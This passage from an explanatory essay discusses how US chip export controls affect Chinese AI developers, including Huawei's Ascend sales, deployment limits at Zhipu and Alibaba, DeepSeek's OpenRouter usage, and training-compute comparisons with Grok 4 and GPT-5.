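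The argument that the controls backfired is stronger for Huawei. The controls, and later Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia's chips, gave it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. DeepSeek's engineers might never have adapted their software to Ascends if they could have bought any chip they wanted. Still, Huawei was selling Ascend chips before 2022, and Beijing already wanted to replace foreign ones. The memory shortage also keeps Huawei from supplying all the customers it has gained.

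Another possibility is that the controls mainly affect how widely Chinese companies can offer their models and how large the models can become in later years. The evidence for an effect on deployment is fairly good. Zhipu rationed its coding subscriptions, and Alibaba's Qwen team had little computing power left for research after serving customers. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the congressional commission on China, says China has nevertheless organised its AI strategy around open models and rapid deployment.

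Open models ease that problem, and developers use them heavily. In the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that offers developers many models, and processed about 85 trillion tokens there, according to China Daily. Some of that work may have run on American companies' chips, so the figure is a better measure of the model's popularity than of China's capacity to serve users.

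For later years, the argument depends on how much larger training runs become. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, about 50 times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Running fast enough to train V4-Pro in nine days, Horinger would need about 15 months for a run the size of Grok 4's. Colossus 2, which has 14 times the computing power, would need about a month. Chinese developers have so far trained models small enough for the chips they have, but they could not easily match a laboratory that made good use of a run as large as Grok 4's.

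But runs of that size may not be worth the expense. Grok 4 scored only 2 points higher on Epoch's index than Alibaba's model, which used about a hundredth as much computation. GPT-5 scored higher than both with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's computation. If better methods continue to matter more than larger runs, the chip shortage will hurt Chinese developers mainly by limiting their experiments and the number of users they can serve.

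The new limits on rented chips and the American campaign against distillation will provide a better test of how much of the gap is due to chips, because both close off ways Chinese developers made up for the shortage. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a forecast that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. Because existing rentals have a grace period until February 2027, models trained entirely under the new limits will not appear until later that year.
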